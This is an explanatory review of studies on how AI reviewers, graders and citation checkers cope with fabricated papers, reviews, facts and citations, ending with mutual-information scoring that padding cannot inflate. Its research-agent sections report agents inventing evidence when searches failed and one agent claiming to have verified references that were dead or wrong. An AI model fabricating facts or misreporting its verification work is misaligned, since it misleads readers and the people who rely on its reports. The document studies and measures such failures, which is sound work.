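AI reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and complain that information is missing when the paper contains it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, describes 37 such cases. The study attributes them to long inputs. When the paper, its supplements and its code no longer fit in the model's working memory, the system summarises them and loses details. An editor therefore can't assume that a complaint about missing text is correct either.

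### Papers with no experiments behind them

For *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues used six versions of their instructions to have GPT-5 write complete papers on AI topics, with invented data for experiments that nobody ran. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper, and the paper's score was the average of their overall ratings.

To decide which scores counted as acceptance, the researchers ran the same panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's own 31.7%. At a second threshold, 6.667, the estimated chance that the human reviewers had accepted a real paper was at least 50%.

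With the most successful of the six versions of the instructions, the panel accepted 67% of the fabricated papers at the higher threshold and 82% at the lower one. With the least successful, it accepted 32% and 49%, about the same as for real submissions. Papers from the other five versions were accepted more often than real submissions. The averages across all six versions were about 47% and 64%.

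The exact percentages are less reliable than this comparison. They seem to be based on about 100 papers per version, with four papers on each topic, so they could easily be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. They also depend heavily on the threshold. The average of three whole-number scores moves in steps of a third of a point, so the two thresholds differ by only one point from one reviewer, but that difference changed the acceptance rate by 15 to 18 percentage points.

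Whether an accepting score was a mistake is also debatable. Reviewers normally trust that the experiments happened, and a paper with strong results deserves a good score if the results are real. The study had no human reviewers read the fabricated papers, so it can't show that people would have done better. Human reviewers do miss some fabrications. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. The fairer criticism of the LLM panel concerns the papers that its own members found suspicious.

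### Concerns that did not lower the score enough

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark which of the panel's reviews included a concern about the paper's integrity. o3's reviews included such a concern for 26% to 51% of the fabricated papers, depending on the version of the instructions. The other two reviewers' reviews did so for 1% to 8%.

The reviewer that raised the concern still gave many of these papers an accepting score. o3 did so in 26% to 52% of its cases and o4-mini in 50% to 100%. o4-mini's higher percentages are less reliable because, judging from the published percentages, it raised concerns about only two to seven papers per version. One of its 100% results was probably two papers out of two.

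Here the reviewer notices a fault but doesn't lower the score enough. The figures don't show how much o3's concerns affected its scores, because the study doesn't report how it scored the papers it had no concerns about. If o3 accepted 30% of the suspicious papers and 80% of the others, its concerns had a large effect. If it accepted 30% and 35%, its concerns had almost no effect. Either way, an editor who sorted papers by score alone would have missed many of the warnings.

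When the researchers added a compulsory fabrication check to the review prompt, the AI reviewers raised concerns about more papers but also accepted more. The check asked for a verdict and quotations from the paper to support it. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, while the acceptance rate rose from 28% to 44% at the higher threshold and from 37% to 58% at the lower one. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers, because the set apparently contained 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones, and the published rates don't separate them. Perhaps the reviewers stopped deducting points for suspected fabrication once they could record it in a separate field, but the study didn't test this explanation.

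Jiang and colleagues instead recommend that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. The flag would then block acceptance even if the reviewer didn't lower the paper's score. This rule is practical only if reviewers don't flag too many honest papers.

### Fifty real papers and fifty fabricated ones

The researchers tested this on the 50 real ICLR submissions and 50 fabricated papers. Each model judged the papers once as part of a full review and once with the check as its only task.

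| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, review and check | 82% | 45% | 67% |
| o3, check only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review and check | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

On 100 papers, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Five of the six results fall in that range. The sixth, o3's 67%, is too high to attribute to luck, so the abstract's claim that detection barely exceeded chance slightly understates o3's accuracy.

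When o3 was asked only to check for fabrication, it caught 49 of the 50 fabricated papers, but mostly because it flagged nearly every paper. It was more selective when asked for a full review. Summarising and criticising a paper may have given it more to base a verdict on, or a prompt only about fabrication may have made it too quick to flag papers.

Even o3's better result would be hard to use at a conference, where far fewer than half of the papers are fabricated. If 20 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 would flag about 16 of them at the rates in the table, along with about 440 honest papers. Only about one flag in 28 would be correct, and a senior reviewer would have to look at nearly half of the submissions.

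The trial also can't show whether o3 was responding to the invented results or to the style of the prose. GPT-5 wrote all the fabricated papers and people presumably wrote most of the real ones, so a model that could only recognise machine-written prose would still have scored well.

### What a reviewer can detect from the text alone

A careful reader can detect a fabrication that contradicts something else in the paper. To test whether the two models could too, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the ICLR papers and left the contradicting evidence in place. In one kind of error, for example, the speed-up is 2.5 times in the abstract but still 2.25 in the results. The models found 12.1% of the errors under an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, tables and figures. Neither found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth in a paper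 whose tables show it rising. Supplying the figures raised the papers' scores but lowered the share of errors found.

No human reviewers looked for the planted errors, and a busy person might also overlook a changed decimal. Newer models are probably better at finding such errors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* describes a 2025 experiment in which AI systems both wrote and reviewed papers. All three AI reviewers of one submission pointed out that it made conflicting claims about its most important biomarker. This is only one example, but the two older models usually missed contradictions of this kind. Scores also differed greatly between reviewers given the same prompt, with GPT-5 averaging 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 4.23.

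Invented numbers can also leave statistical traces that human readers struggle to see. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) trained a detector on results tables from real language-processing papers and from papers that GPT-4o had made up. The fabricated tables had conventional-looking headings, but their numbers were too regular and had fewer of the arithmetic relations that connect real measurements. The detector's AUC was 0.987 on new papers from the same sources. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables without the surrounding papers reached only 0.66.

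The detector did much worse on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its AUC was still 0.883, but an editor who wants few false accusations would use a strict setting. When set to flag about 5% of honest papers, it caught 93% of the GPT-4o papers and 22% of the GPT-5.2 papers. The study included no AI-written papers with real results, so the detector may have partly learned how a model lays out a table.

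If the invented results are plausible and consistent with one another, the paper may read exactly as an honest one would. No reviewer, however capable, could then detect the fabrication from the text alone. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) gives the example of ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. Even if every ablation in a paper were invented, a reviewer with only the manuscript could not find out.

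*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that audits of AI-made research were significantly more accurate at detecting all four of the faults tested when they used the logs and code as well as the paper. One fault was choosing which results to report after seeing them all. The log helps to reveal this because it includes the rejected results, which the finished paper omits. A determined fabricator could invent a log too, but would then have far more material to keep consistent.

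No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers using 2026 models as reviewers. These models would probably find more contradictions than o3 did and raise fewer false alarms, but they would still need the logs or the data to detect a fabricated paper that is internally consistent.

### Invented product reviews

Readers have even less to check a product review against. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods and 25 that OpenAI's o1 wrote from product information, such as the description and price. The generated reviews resemble the peer reviews written from an abstract, because o1 had read about each product but never used it.

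A sample of 288 British adults judged all 50 reviews as real or fake. Seven language models, including o1 itself, judged each review three times.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 50.8% | 35.6% to 50% |
| Real reviews judged real | 66% | 83% |
| Fake reviews judged fake | 36% | 9% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 67 | 86 |

People and models both tended to accept reviews as real. People accepted 66% of the real reviews and 64% of the fake ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. On average, the models accepted 83% of the real reviews and 91% of the fakes. Grok-3 accepted everything, and o1 labelled its own fake reviews as fake in only one of 75 judgements. DeepSeek-R1 rejected the most reviews, but it rejected 61% of the real ones and only 31% of the fakes.

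The two groups also relied on different cues. People were more suspicious of reviews with high star ratings, so they caught more of the fakes among them but also rejected more of the real ones. The models were more likely to accept longer reviews as real, which made them more accurate on longer real reviews and less accurate on longer fakes, as one would expect if they treated detail as a sign of experience. The fakes averaged 66 words and the real reviews 36, which may be why the models favored the fakes.

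The test used only 25 fake reviews, all written by one model, so these results may not apply to fake reviews in general. A few of the reviews labelled real may also be fake. Meng and colleagues cite a British government estimate that at least one in ten product reviews on shopping sites is fake. A judge who correctly called one of these mislabelled reviews fake would have been marked wrong.

The models' results are also out of date. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 36,427 documents, including news, essays, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 written by people. On a smaller sample, accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. But the documents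 averaged 751 words, and a 66-word product review gives a model much less evidence. A current model would probably catch far more than 9% of the fakes, but how many more is uncertain.

Better detection of AI writing wouldn't settle whether an experience was real, because a customer can have a chatbot tidy up a true account and a seller can make up a story by hand. Desai and colleagues partly address the tidied-up account by also asking the models who had supplied the ideas, which Claude Fable 5.2 judged correctly 97% of the time. This doesn't help with the seller's story, since both the ideas and the words are human. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify purchases. A purchase record would expose a reviewer who never bought the product, but not one who bought it and never used it.

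## Research reports and invented citations

A research agent, or deep research agent, is an LLM system that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Unlike a product review, a research report has sources that a reader can look up. But checking the report properly is a lot of work, because a grader has to open each source, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

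Checking every citation would still miss any invented fact that an agent states without one. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, warns that existing automatic source checks usually cover only passages with explicit citations, and that LLM graders may miss faults that only an expert would notice.

### Facts invented to fill gaps

Agents sometimes invent facts when a search fails. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether one fruit-fly gene regulates another. The agent repeatedly tried and failed to open the most relevant paper. In its answer, it cited "recent large-scale genomic experiments" as confirmation, although it had found none.

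*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025, by the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO) sorts the faults in about 1,000 agent reports into 14 types, using a scheme called DEFT. The most common type, with 18.95% of all faults, was fabricated content, such as professional-sounding methods or references with no factual basis. Failure to gather enough outside information was second, with 16.30%. These two faults tended to occur together, which fits the idea that agents invent facts to fill gaps.

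The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two of the cases. One agent claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, a figure that isn't public. Another listed 24 references and insisted it had verified them all, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of original research.

The 18.95% is a share of faults, not of reports or claims. Language models also did much of the labelling. Experts compared a model's labels with their own for two agents and found good agreement, but only on three broad categories (reasoning, retrieval and generation), not on the 14 types. If the labelling models missed the most convincing inventions, the true share is higher. The OPPO team calls this fault "strategic" fabrication, but a finished report can't show whether the agent had a strategy.

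The same team built FINDER, a set of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items written by experts. A report can do well on the checklist and still have poor citations. The agent MiroFlow passed the most items in English, 72%, but its citation accuracy was only 23%. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research passed 58% of the items and had a citation accuracy of 66%. A grader that only checks for required content would rank MiroFlow higher, which is the wrong order for a reader who cares about evidence.

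### Planting known faults in agents' work

Nobody knows all the faults in a real report, so it is hard to say how many a grader missed. Wang, He and colleagues therefore built their benchmark, REFLECT, by adding faults themselves. An LLM rewrote one step in an agent's record (its log of searches, results and notes) or one passage in a finished report, while the rest stayed the same. Two annotators then checked that each new version contained the intended fault and that the original did not.

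| Where the fault is | Types of fault | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the record | Repeating old searches; summarising without noticing gaps; leaving out evidence; inventing evidence | 140 |
| Tool use in the record | Choosing the wrong tool; dropping a condition of the question; entering a wrong name or number; returning irrelevant results; citing the wrong source; stating a fact that no source contains | 132 |
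| Finished report | Missing part of the question; drifting off topic; giving a bad citation; omitting evidence; inventing facts; writing badly; being incoherent | 200 |

In one pair, the agent's plan for explaining tax rates was changed to include a made-up US Congressional Budget Office finding that over 60% of taxpayers miscalculate their rate. In another, two citation numbers were swapped.

Fourteen graders scored the original and the faulty version separately. A grader succeeded on a pair only if it scored the original higher, so a tie counted as a failure. The table shows the success rates of seven graders.

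| Grader | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best results in the three columns were 45.7%, 54.5% and 47.5%. These are poor, but ties count as failures, so a grader can score below 50% and still prefer the original more often than the faulty version. For example, a grader that preferred the original in 40% of pairs, preferred the faulty version in 10% and gave equal scores in the rest would have a success rate of 40%. Qwen3-32B's 0% on reasoning almost certainly comes from ties, since even random scores would sometimes have favoured the original.

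Some ties were also reasonable. One planted fault changed "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a sensible editor might give both versions the same grade. An invented finding is more serious, so the results for faults of evidence matter more.

Wang, He and colleagues write that graders were especially poor at verifying evidence, which is true of the agents' records. On reasoning faults that involved missing or invented evidence, the best grader succeeded in 38% of pairs, compared with 57.5% for shallow summaries. On tool-use faults that involved wrong sources or unsupported facts, the best result was 52%. GPT-5.4 noticed the wrong choice of tool in 91% of pairs, but there were only 11 pairs. In finished reports, evidence faults were no harder than most others. The best grader succeeded in 52% of those pairs, compared with 43% for missing or off-topic content and 50%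 for bad writing.

Graders did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37% to 56% on reasoning and from 38% to 55% on reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24% to 55% on reasoning and from 33% to 57% on reports. A single bad sentence affects the score of its own paragraph much more than the score of a long report. The improvement may be hard to reproduce in ordinary use, because nobody knows in advance which passage contains the fault. The grader would have to score every passage, and averaging those scores could hide the fault again. Reporting the lowest passage score might avoid that, but it could also cause more false alarms.

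The graders also did worse when they had to pick the original from a group that included four to seven faulty versions. Developers often use graders this way, keeping the highest-scoring of several reports from an agent. A grader that usually prefers a sound report to one faulty version can still choose badly when there are several, because it only has to overrate one of them.

### Checking one claim against one source

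Graders do much better when someone has already divided the report into single claims and supplied the source for each. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight graders on this narrower task. They had a long report written on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and introduced errors into about 60% of its claims. This gave them 624 claims, each paired with a cited web page. For each pair, the grader received the page's text and judged whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim.

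One claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines Taylor series as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

The two questions produced 1,248 decisions. Six language models proposed the correct answers, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. By these answers, 79.3% of the pages were relevant, but only 18.4% supported their claims. About 40% of the claims were unaltered, so more than half of those must also have lacked support, and the report evidently had many bad citations before any claims were altered.

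Leung and colleagues measured the graders with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that takes both kinds of error into account:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of good citations accepted, FP the number of bad ones accepted and FN the number of good ones rejected. F1 is high only if a grader accepts most of the good citations and few of the bad ones. It does not directly count the bad citations that the grader correctly rejects.

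GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 for relevance, 0.908. Because most of the pages were relevant, a grader that accepted every page without reading it would score about 0.885, and six of the eight graders scored lower than this baseline. Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure because it would give the accept-everything grader a zero. GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.636, so it distinguished relevant pages from irrelevant ones reasonably well.

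Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 on support, 0.750, but the graders' scores were too close to show which was best. A grader that accepted everything would score only about 0.31 on support, so 0.750 is the stronger result even though the number is lower.

Small models probably kept up because the task requires little knowledge. The grader reads one claim and one page and answers a yes-or-no question, so it mainly needs to read carefully. Similarly, a small model with an answer key had outperformed GPT-4o without one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an only slightly higher F1 for relevance than GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest grader (0.866 against 0.851), but cost 49 times as much per decision.

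The comparison somewhat favours the two leaders, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, because they were among the six models that proposed the answers used for grading. When all six agreed, their answer was used unless the human reviewer overruled it. On the 378 disputed decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, with an F1 of 0.832, but Opus fell to 0.672 on support, where GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.780. The test uses only one report, so the ranking could change with another.

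### Equal scores and opposite errors

Two graders with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. This table compares two of them on the question of support. The counts are calculated from the published F1 scores and error rates.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Good citations rejected, out of about 115 | 21 | 54 |
| Bad citations accepted, out of about 509 | 71 | 12 |

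GPT-5.4-mini is lenient and misses more unsupported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B is strict and raises more false alarms. F1 weighs both kinds of error equally, so a lenient grader and a strict one can get similar scores. GPT-OSS-120B is the better choice for an editor who wants to catch every unsupported claim, but an editor with little time to investigate false alarms may prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

The difference also matters in training. A lenient grader rewards a model for some citations that don't support its claims, while a strict one fails to reward nearly half of the good ones, which could teach the model to cite less or hedge more. Leung and colleagues found that strictness was the more common problem. The graders rejected at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors, such as half-truths and wrong attributions, but most graders also rejected many sound citations.

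### Court cases that don't exist

A grader can compare a claim with a source only if the source exists. Language models often attach real authors to invented titles. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes these citations as nearly impossible to tell from real ones without looking them up.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

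To test whether AI can catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 short legal texts. Most are excerpts from briefs filed before 2022, and half of these excerpts contain planted errors. The main checker was an agent that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. Using GPT-5, the agent found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without search.

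The GPT-5 agent's weakness was false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a real error. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, flagged passages more selectively. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct, so its F1 score was higher (0.688 compared with 0.550).

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 agent | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
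| Case that doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name of one case with the citation of another | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated ruling | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

The 100% for non-existent cases is partly because the test was easy. Liu and colleagues created these cases by citing series of court reports that don't exist, so a checker could reject them without looking for the case. The second row is closer to what language models produce, such as a plausible name attached to the volume and page of another case. The GPT-5 agent found all of those too.

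A checker can also mistake a genuine citation for an error when a database has no record of it. The test set contained 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found on CourtListener. The agent flagged 66% of these as errors with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 25% with GPT-5, which more often checked other sources before deciding. Page numbers were also hard to check because many free copies of court opinions don't include them. Better access to legal databases would probably help with both problems more than a better model would.

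A checker also has to confirm that a cited case supports the claim it is cited for. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support, and a checker that only confirmed the authority exists would approve those citations.

Demir also tested whether models can recognise when none of the options is correct. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and five possible descriptions of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct description with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none". Six language models still chose a description in 38% to 86% of these questions. They ran on their lowest reasoning settings and might do better with more time. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option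 instead of writing an answer, did best, wrongly choosing a description in 30%. But Jev also answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did include the correct description, while the language models did so for fewer than 8%.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific references are easier to look up than court cases, yet many invented ones still appear in papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles.

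A title that matches nothing may be invented, but it may also contain a typing error or belong to an obscure work. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how many references went unmatched before LLMs were in wide use and counted only the increase since then. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

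This method gives a total without identifying which references are fake. The total is probably too low, because it leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't contain. Zhao and colleagues also accepted a title if Google Scholar listed several papers that cited it. Some invented references now appear there because other papers have repeated them, so a fake that enough authors copy would pass this check. An AI grader that relies on a search engine could make the same mistake.

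Existing checks caught few of the invented citations. Moderators at arXiv reject some submissions before they appear, and the rejected papers had invented citations at 4.5 times the rate of accepted papers. But most papers are accepted, and an estimated 78.8% of the invented citations got through with them. This is unsurprising, because the moderators don't systematically check reference lists.

Journals have more time to check, but they did little better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the references they counted as hallucinated were still there in the published versions. Some of these may have been real works that were missing from the databases, and the journals were right to keep those.

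Many papers had only one or a few invented references, while papers in which at least half of the references were unmatched remained rare. This is the hardest case for a grader that gives one overall score, because a paper with 49 real references and one fake will look almost the same as a paper with 50 real ones, and a fair score might barely differ. Looking up every reference is more promising, and an ordinary program can do most of the title lookups.

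### How a citation affects a model's answer

A fake reference could also do more damage than an ordinary error if it made a model more likely to accept the claim beside it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested the effect of citations on seven models. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. It tests how models answer, not how they grade. The models responded to a claim, and another model judged whether the response was factually wrong.

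Fabricated citations reduced accuracy most when the claim was true. They raised the error rate on true claims from 18% to 37% for GPT-5.4 mini, from 32% to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 13% to 16% for DeepSeek V3.2. Real citations also raised this error rate in six of the seven models.

Khurana and colleagues attribute this to the influence of authority, but the results for false claims suggest a different explanation for some models. A fabricated citation made GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to make errors on false claims. If these models disputed more claims, both true and false, once a citation was attached, the citation made them less likely to accept a claim, not more. Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini did make more errors on false claims, as one would expect if they trusted the citation.

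Some suspicion was justified, because about half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. The "real" citations for general-knowledge claims came from law, science and medicine, so a reader might see a medical paper cited for a fact about a film.

### Fake references shown to graders

Few tests have measured how graders respond to fake references, and they don't settle how much such references raise a score. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for "authority bias" by having a model invent a plausible book, with author, year and page number, as the source for a sentence. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) cites evidence that graders treat even irrelevant references as a sign of quality, but its own experiments did not reproduce the effect. Adding references to answers did not raise the scores given by GPT-4o-mini, which often called the references unnecessary and marked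 the answers down. At least some of those references were genuine, so the experiments mostly tested padding with citations rather than fabrication.

A newer test, in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), uses citations that are certainly fake. A model added one or two invented studies and some academic jargon to wrong answers, and was instructed to leave the main claim unchanged. It also rewrote the correct answers in a casual, hedged style. The test realistically represents a confident fabricator competing with a modest expert, but if a grader chooses the wrong answer, the cause could be the fake studies, the jargon or the correct answer's hesitant tone.

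A cleaner test would replace some of a report's real references with invented ones in the same format, leave the text unchanged and see whether the score falls. REFLECT comes closest, with 26 pairs in which the faulty report has a bad citation. But some of these bad citations are misplaced citation numbers rather than fake sources, and the main results combine bad citations with other faults of evidence.

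## Scoring shared information instead of quality

Most of the graders described so far had to judge how good a text is, and a plausible text can score well while containing very little information. An alternative is to measure how much a text helps to predict what another reader of the same source wrote. Two reviewers who have both studied a paper tend to notice some of the same things, such as a weak baseline in the third experiment, so one review makes parts of the other easier to predict. A review written from the abstract alone can help to predict only what can be inferred from the abstract.

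### Paying raters to predict one another

The idea comes from economics. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) looked for a way to reward honest ratings of products, papers and proposals when nobody can check the ratings against a known fact. Paying raters for agreeing with each other fails when one opinion is more common than the other. Suppose, as in their example, that a product is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and that a good product satisfies 85% of customers and a mediocre one 45%. A dissatisfied customer should conclude that the product is probably mediocre, but there is still a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied. If customers are paid for agreeing, the dissatisfied customer can expect to earn more by claiming to be satisfied.

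Their solution, peer prediction, uses each customer's rating to calculate probabilities for another customer's rating. The first customer's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the rating the other customer actually reports. If the dissatisfied customer is honest, the system gives a 54% chance to "satisfied" and 46% to "dissatisfied", and the customer's expected score is −0.69. If the customer lies, the system gives 71% and 29%, which overstates the chance of "satisfied", and the expected score falls to −0.75. Honesty therefore earns a slightly higher expected score, and the customer doesn't have to calculate anything.

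This works only if the other raters are honest too. Suppose all customers claim to be satisfied whatever happened. Each would always score the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34, while honest customers would average −0.63. A group that always gives the same uninformative answer can therefore outscore an honest group. The same problem arises if chatbots write all the reviews.

With two possible ratings, the probabilities are easy to calculate, but nobody could list the probability of every possible peer review. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Xu and colleagues used a language model to estimate the probability of a given review. They put the first review in the model's prompt and score it by the log-probability that the model then gives to the second review. They expected careful reviews to score better, because a careless one helps to predict comments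 that suit most machine-learning papers but can miss specifics such as an elegant proof.

### Why rewording cannot add information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one text helps to predict another. If X is the review under test and Y is the reference review, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers all possible pairs of reviews. If the two reviews are unrelated, p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

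A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, limits what a rewriter can do. If someone makes a new text X′ from X with no other access to the paper or to the reference, then

I(X′;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Rewriting X into X′ can lose information about the reference but can't add any, because the rewriter has no other source of it. Polishing the prose, adding stock sentences or making the tone more confident therefore can't increase the mutual information.

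The theorem holds on average over many papers, so a single reworded review may still happen to come closer to its reference. It also assumes that the rewriter knows nothing else about the paper, which may be false for a language model that saw the paper in training. Finally, it applies to the true mutual information, which software can only estimate. Xu and colleagues (2026) show that if the estimate is never off by more than ε, rewriting can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. They call this a strong condition, because the estimate has to be accurate for manipulated texts as well as ordinary ones.

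The theorem covers a human review with half its sentences removed, but not a review written from the abstract alone, because that review isn't derived from the human one. A human review that spends little space restating the paper may share less information with a second reviewer's review than the abstract does. Plain mutual information could then give the abstract-only review a higher score than the human one.

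### GEM and GEM-S

GEM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates mutual information with a language model. Since p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x), the fraction inside the logarithm simplifies to p(y|x) / p(y). For one pair of reviews, this gives

GEM = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to compute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in the reference review, given the tokens before it. They added up the logarithms of these probabilities. They did this once with the candidate review in the prompt and once without, and the difference between the two totals is the candidate's score.

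GEM-S gives the model the abstract, a, both times:

GEM-S = log p(y|x,a) − log p(y|a)

This removes credit for anything the abstract already reveals. In theory, a review written from the abstract alone should score exactly zero on average, because it adds only the writer's general knowledge and arbitrary choices to the abstract, and these contain no further information about the paper.

Here is an invented example with two candidates: a thin review written from the abstract and an informed review by someone who read the paper.

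| What the model has in its prompt | Log-probability of the second review |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −200 |
| The abstract | −190 |
| The thin review | −190 |
| The informed review | −182 |
| The abstract and the thin review | −190 |
| The abstract and the informed review | −178 |

GEM gives the thin review a score of −190 − (−200) = 10 and the informed one 18. With natural logarithms, a score of 10 means the thin review made the second review about 22,000 times more probable. The thin review therefore gets more than half the informed review's score without containing anything from the body of the paper. GEM-S uses −190 as the baseline instead of −200, and gives the thin review 0 and the informed one 12.

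The abstract also accounts for much of the score in practice. GPT-4o's reviews of full ICLR papers averaged 48.0 on GEM and 18.7 on GEM-S, about 60% lower when the scoring model had the abstract.

Two reviews of the same paper share its jargon, and two reviews by the same model share a style. Both kinds of overlap would raise the score, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o first reduce every review to short lines such as "The reviewer criticizes" followed by a brief complaint, leaving out the paper's topic, methods and findings. But a correct objection to Theorem 2 and an invented one may then both become a line saying that the reviewer criticizes the theory. In that case, GEM can detect that two reviewers had the same kind of complaint, but not whether the complaint was true.

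### Results for abstract-only reviews

Xu and colleagues applied both scores to the 300 ICLR 2023 reviews on which the GPT-4o grader had preferred the abstract-only versions (d = +0.715).

| Change to the human review | d for GEM | d for GEM-S |
|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Gaps refilled with filler | −0.308 | −0.206 |
| Replaced by a review written from the abstract | −0.191 | −0.566 |
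| Rephrased by GPT-4o | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | −0.107 | −0.114 |
| Padded | −0.063 | −0.070 |

GEM and GEM-S scores both fell when information was missing, and neither rose after rewording or padding. For the abstract-only reviews, GEM-S fell about three times as much as GEM, as expected from its design.

A preference for human writing is unlikely to explain these drops. When Claude 3 Sonnet reviewed full papers under slightly different instructions, its GEM score was the second highest of 20 models and above that of the human reviewers. This suggests that its abstract-only reviews lost points because of missing content. The GPT-4o grader's scores could not establish this.

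But the effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random human review would outscore a random abstract-only one about 55 times in 100 on GEM and 66 times in 100 on GEM-S. Both are much better than the GPT-4o grader's 31, but an editor could not rely on either metric to judge a single review. They would be more useful for comparing two models or two reviewers over many papers, because much of the noise would average out.

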